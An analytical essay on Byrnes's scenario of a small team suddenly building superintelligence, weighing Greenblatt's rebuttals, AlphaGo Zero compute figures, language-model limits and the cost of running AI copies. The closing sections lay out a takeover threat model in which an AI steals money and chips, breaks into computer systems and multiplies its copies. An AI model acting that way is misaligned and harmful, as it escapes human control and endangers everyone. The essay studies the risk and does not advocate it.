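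Byrnes's scenario doesn't require AI that improves itself. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of progress as the effort that goes into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Yudkowsky argues that progress would suddenly speed up because AI would join the research, greatly increasing the effort. In Byrnes's scenario, the difficulty is low enough that human researchers could make the few remaining improvements themselves, even if the k of AI research were below 1. He agrees that AI would eventually speed up its own development, but he thinks an AI brilliant at AI research would already be brilliant at everything else, so the decisive change would have happened by then.

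Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations would be able to train a superintelligence once the method became known, so he has little faith in compute caps.

### Greenblatt's reply

Byrnes challenged doubters to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed efficiency. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he suggested that the first version to match top experts might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime. Training that version would cost about $28 million on Byrnes's figure for a lifetime's learning, or about $420 million on the higher estimate. A lab could pay for that immediately, but a small developer would have to wait for better algorithms or cheaper chips. Greenblatt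 expects someone with a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

He also denied that a simple core leads to quick development. Someone could explain the essentials of a modern language model in about 30 pages, he wrote, but researchers still needed many years to develop one. Byrnes responded in February 2026 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributing most of those years to problems with data and large clusters that his new paradigm would avoid. Within days, readers' objections led him to raise his estimate of the gains from better learning methods since 2018 from a factor of 3 to 5 to a factor of about 10. Both estimates exclude the transformer and Chinchilla. The higher estimate weakens his case a little because it implies that the core method needed more improvements.

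Greenblatt's other main argument was that developers could combine the new method with language models, or train it on huge amounts of human text, which would make early versions useful sooner and progress smoother. Byrnes thought copying would get in the way of learning. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when she doesn't understand him, and a device in her brain that made her repeat his words instead would not help her learn. Greenblatt answered that developers only need to find some way of using the text, whether or not the brain has one. The history of Go gives some support to both views. The original AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and AlphaGo Zero later did better without them.

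Byrnes suggested that the new paradigm might surpass language models as AlphaGo surpassed older Go programs. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison fits poorly with a small developer working in a basement, because it implies that language models will first automate much of human work and that the method that overtakes them will use vast computing power, as AlphaGo did.

Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. He said he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. Renting 32 H100s for a year costs about $560,000, so this is close to an estimate for a small developer, though his two-week limit is much stricter than Byrnes's two years. He also thought the enormous investment in AI was evidence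 against Byrnes's view, but only by a factor of about two.

### How AlphaGo Zero passed the best players

Byrnes cited AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned by playing against itself. He argued that it took a lot of work to make such a program as good as a skilled human, and very little more to make it far better than any human. Greenblatt checked this against AlphaGo Zero's training record. Between hours 15 and 40 of one run, its Elo rating rose from 2,400, about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player, to 4,000, somewhat above the best. A 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss, so a 1,600-point lead means about 10,000 wins for every loss.

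The program had used 2.7 times as much compute by hour 40 as by hour 15. Greenblatt estimated that it had improved by 1.9 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's abilities vary. At that rate, ten times the compute would improve it by about 4.4 standard deviations (1.9/log₁₀(2.7) ≈ 4.4). He thought the true figure was between two and four, because comparing points within one run can exaggerate the rate of improvement. The final AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

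He estimated that going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman program, at 7.5, would take 30 to 300 times more compute. The table gives the exact multiples for this 5.5-deviation gap and applies them to an AI whose first skilled version cost $28,000 to train. The last row uses the gain of 1.2 that Greenblatt expects for AI in general when it reaches the level of top humans.

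| Standard deviations gained per tenfold compute | Extra compute | Cost of the superhuman version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | about $0.7 million |
| 2 | 560 times | about $16 million |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | about $1.1 billion |

Byrnes can reasonably reply that he was talking about research effort, and that running the same program for longer takes hardly any. The difference between the first two rows would be trivial for a lab, but it matters a great deal to a small developer, whose budget covers only the first. Go is also an unusually favourable case, because a program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one. A program learning biology or business would have to wait for results.

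### What if the brain needed twenty ideas?

Another commenter accepted that the cortex might be simple but asked why it should depend on only one idea. The brain might combine something like 20 innovations, each hard to discover. Since evolution proceeds by useful steps, each innovation would have made an animal a little smarter even before the rest were in place. Researchers who found a few of them might get an AI that was extremely expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker, and would then have to find the rest. The commenter wrote that the genome has plenty of room for 20 ideas, and that even the cortex's six layers leave room for six.

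Byrnes answered that the incomplete versions would not seem impressive. He thought language models already do so much that nobody would notice a brain-like AI until it did something language models couldn't, and that it would be almost finished by then. He also thought developers who hoped to add some of the 20 ideas to language models would be disappointed, because the parts outside the cortex are either useless to a language model or already familiar to AI researchers.

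The commenter replied that this describes a world in which the hard work comes before the threshold, without explaining why it shouldn't continue afterwards.

Byrnes's reply becomes easier to defend as language models improve, because a new AI has to do more before it stands out. But a brain-like AI would then face much stronger rivals.

### Testing the limits of language models

The scenario depends on Byrnes's belief that language models will never become superintelligent, no matter how much developers refine them. In 2025 he grouped them with ordinary programming tools and predicted that they would remain aids and never become autonomous researchers. Events in 2026 count heavily against that prediction, especially the 3-SAT discovery and the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI does largely on its own.

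Byrnes restated his view in July 2026 in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, arguing that language models get most of their ability from copying people and comparatively little from reinforcement learning. In his made-up example, copying raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning raises it from there to 90%. Copying therefore contributes 322 doublings of that chance, and reinforcement learning about 10. He granted that the last ten make a huge practical difference.

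If he is right, language models should be good at recombining human ideas but poor at building new bodies of knowledge. He noted that mathematicians could follow an AI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture using concepts they already had. AlphaZero, by contrast, had gone beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours.

The results since then are mixed. The 3-SAT algorithm and the much more intricate Riemann proof both build on existing techniques, as Byrnes would expect. Epoch AI's tests of real work also support his view. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 are harder for him to explain, although those environments are far smaller than a new science.

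Byrnes proposed a better test in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He suggested training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject and asking questions that go beyond them. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it works, whereas a student's brain changes over months of studying a textbook, so that each chapter prepares her for the next. Byrnes predicted that the model would fail, because each time it produced a token it would have to use a fixed number of layers to make sense of many new concepts that build on one another. Nobody had tried the experiment when he wrote.

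One commenter objected that a model can write notes and read them back, so each step of its reasoning can build on the last. Byrnes replied that the notes only add pages to a textbook the model doesn't understand. The commenter also argued that automating AI research might require few entirely new concepts, since models already have so much knowledge of the field. This second argument matters more for the last-straw theory, because the labs' language-model agents could fail Byrnes's test and still find the new paradigm first.

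Byrnes left open whether frequent retraining could give language models the ability they lack, continual learning. A commenter mentioned a February 2026 method from the company Sakana AI, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to the model's parameters. Byrnes didn't think this amounted to real continual learning. A method that did would be a missing piece that developers could add to the models they already have.

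Byrnes's claim is difficult to refute in other ways. He says that hardly any single task can test for the ability he means, because an AI might already know how to do it. In July he also said he found it tricky to turn the limitation into predictions. He was confident that language models could not wipe out humanity and then colonise the galaxy, but less sure that they could not wipe out humanity.

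### When a new paradigm might arrive, and who would use it

Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the next paradigm would probably take 5 to 25 years. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten made a rough calculation using Lindy's Law, the rule that something that has lasted t years will probably last about as long again. Under this rule, the chance that it ends within another x years is x/(t + x), which reaches 25% when x is t/3.

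Language models based on the transformer arrived nine years before Alexander wrote, so he gave a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, which gives a 25% chance of an advance of that size within about five years. The same formula gives a 36% chance of a successor to the transformer within five years, which is probably more than Byrnes would accept. The formula is only a rule of thumb, and it doesn't estimate whether the advance would produce AGI or come from a small team, and the transformer came from Google.

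Alexander expects the labs to take over any new paradigm that works. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the labs now have the computers. He thinks they won't risk much on alternatives while language models keep improving. If progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had and then continue where they left off. An outsider could therefore work undisturbed while language models were doing well, which is the situation Byrnes describes. But if the outsider had published the idea, it would be among the proposals the labs would try.

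Well-known researchers with an unproven idea don't have to stay small either. At two dollars per chip per hour, the $1 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised in 2024 would rent about 57,000 chips for a year, while a small developer's $1 million would rent about 57.

### Six workers against a lab

Suppose a small developer succeeds and has $100,000 left. At two dollars an hour, that buys 50,000 chip-hours, or about 5.7 chips running for a year. If each human-level AI occupies one chip, the developer can run about six of them. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 25 full-time people. Karpathy's $73 nanochat run used 24 chip-hours at about three dollars each. At that price, the developer could run only about four AIs.

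The number of copies depends mostly on how much computing a mind needs:

| Operations a second for one mind | Basis | What $100,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Byrnes's upper limit divided by 100 | 2,300 copies for a year |
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's upper limit | 23 copies for a year |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | One whole H100 for each copy | 6 copies for a year |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | Metaculus median in early 2023 | 1 copy for less than three days |

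Memory would probably lower the top figure, because copies that learn different things each have to store what they know. In every row, a lab with 300,000 chips could run about 50,000 times as many copies as the developer, so a more efficient method would not narrow the gap. Byrnes compares the finished superintelligence to a million von Neumanns thinking at great speed. At one chip each, a million copies would cost $2 million an hour even at human speed, so a small developer's entire budget would last 30 minutes.

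The developer could try to expand before a lab learned the method. If each copy sold its work for $50 an hour around the clock, it would earn $8,400 a week, enough to rent 25 chips for the following week. Six copies would become 150 after one week and about 94,000 after three. But the developer would have to find customers for all that work, and chip owners would raise their prices or run out of chips long before then. The growth would also attract attention. Even with these limits, a lead of a few months could be worth far more to the owner of a human-level AI than it was to Bednorz and Müller.

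Secrecy is therefore essential. Byrnes's scenario makes it easier, because a developer who needs no investors or customers can work without telling anyone. But if training takes two weeks on ten chips, another lab that learned the method could train its own version in that time and test thousands of variations at once. Byrnes thinks any leak would make progress even more abrupt. A group that kept the method secret might be able to slow down for testing, but he expects this to gain months at most.

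A superintelligence might also steal the computing power it lacked. Byrnes thinks it could earn or steal large sums and break into almost every computer system within days or weeks, and that each stolen chip would make it better at stealing more. To match a lab with 300,000 chips, six copies would have to double about 16 times. Christiano has suggested that earlier, trustworthy AI could use up such opportunities first, for instance by making computers more secure. Byrnes replies that a much more capable system would find opportunities that weaker ones had missed. This would work against the labs' models only if they were very far behind, which again depends on his view that language models will reach a limit.

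Even if it worked, the developer might not benefit. Byrnes expects that, without a breakthrough in safety research, this kind of AI would have no concern for the people who built it, in which case the AI would hold the decisive advantage.
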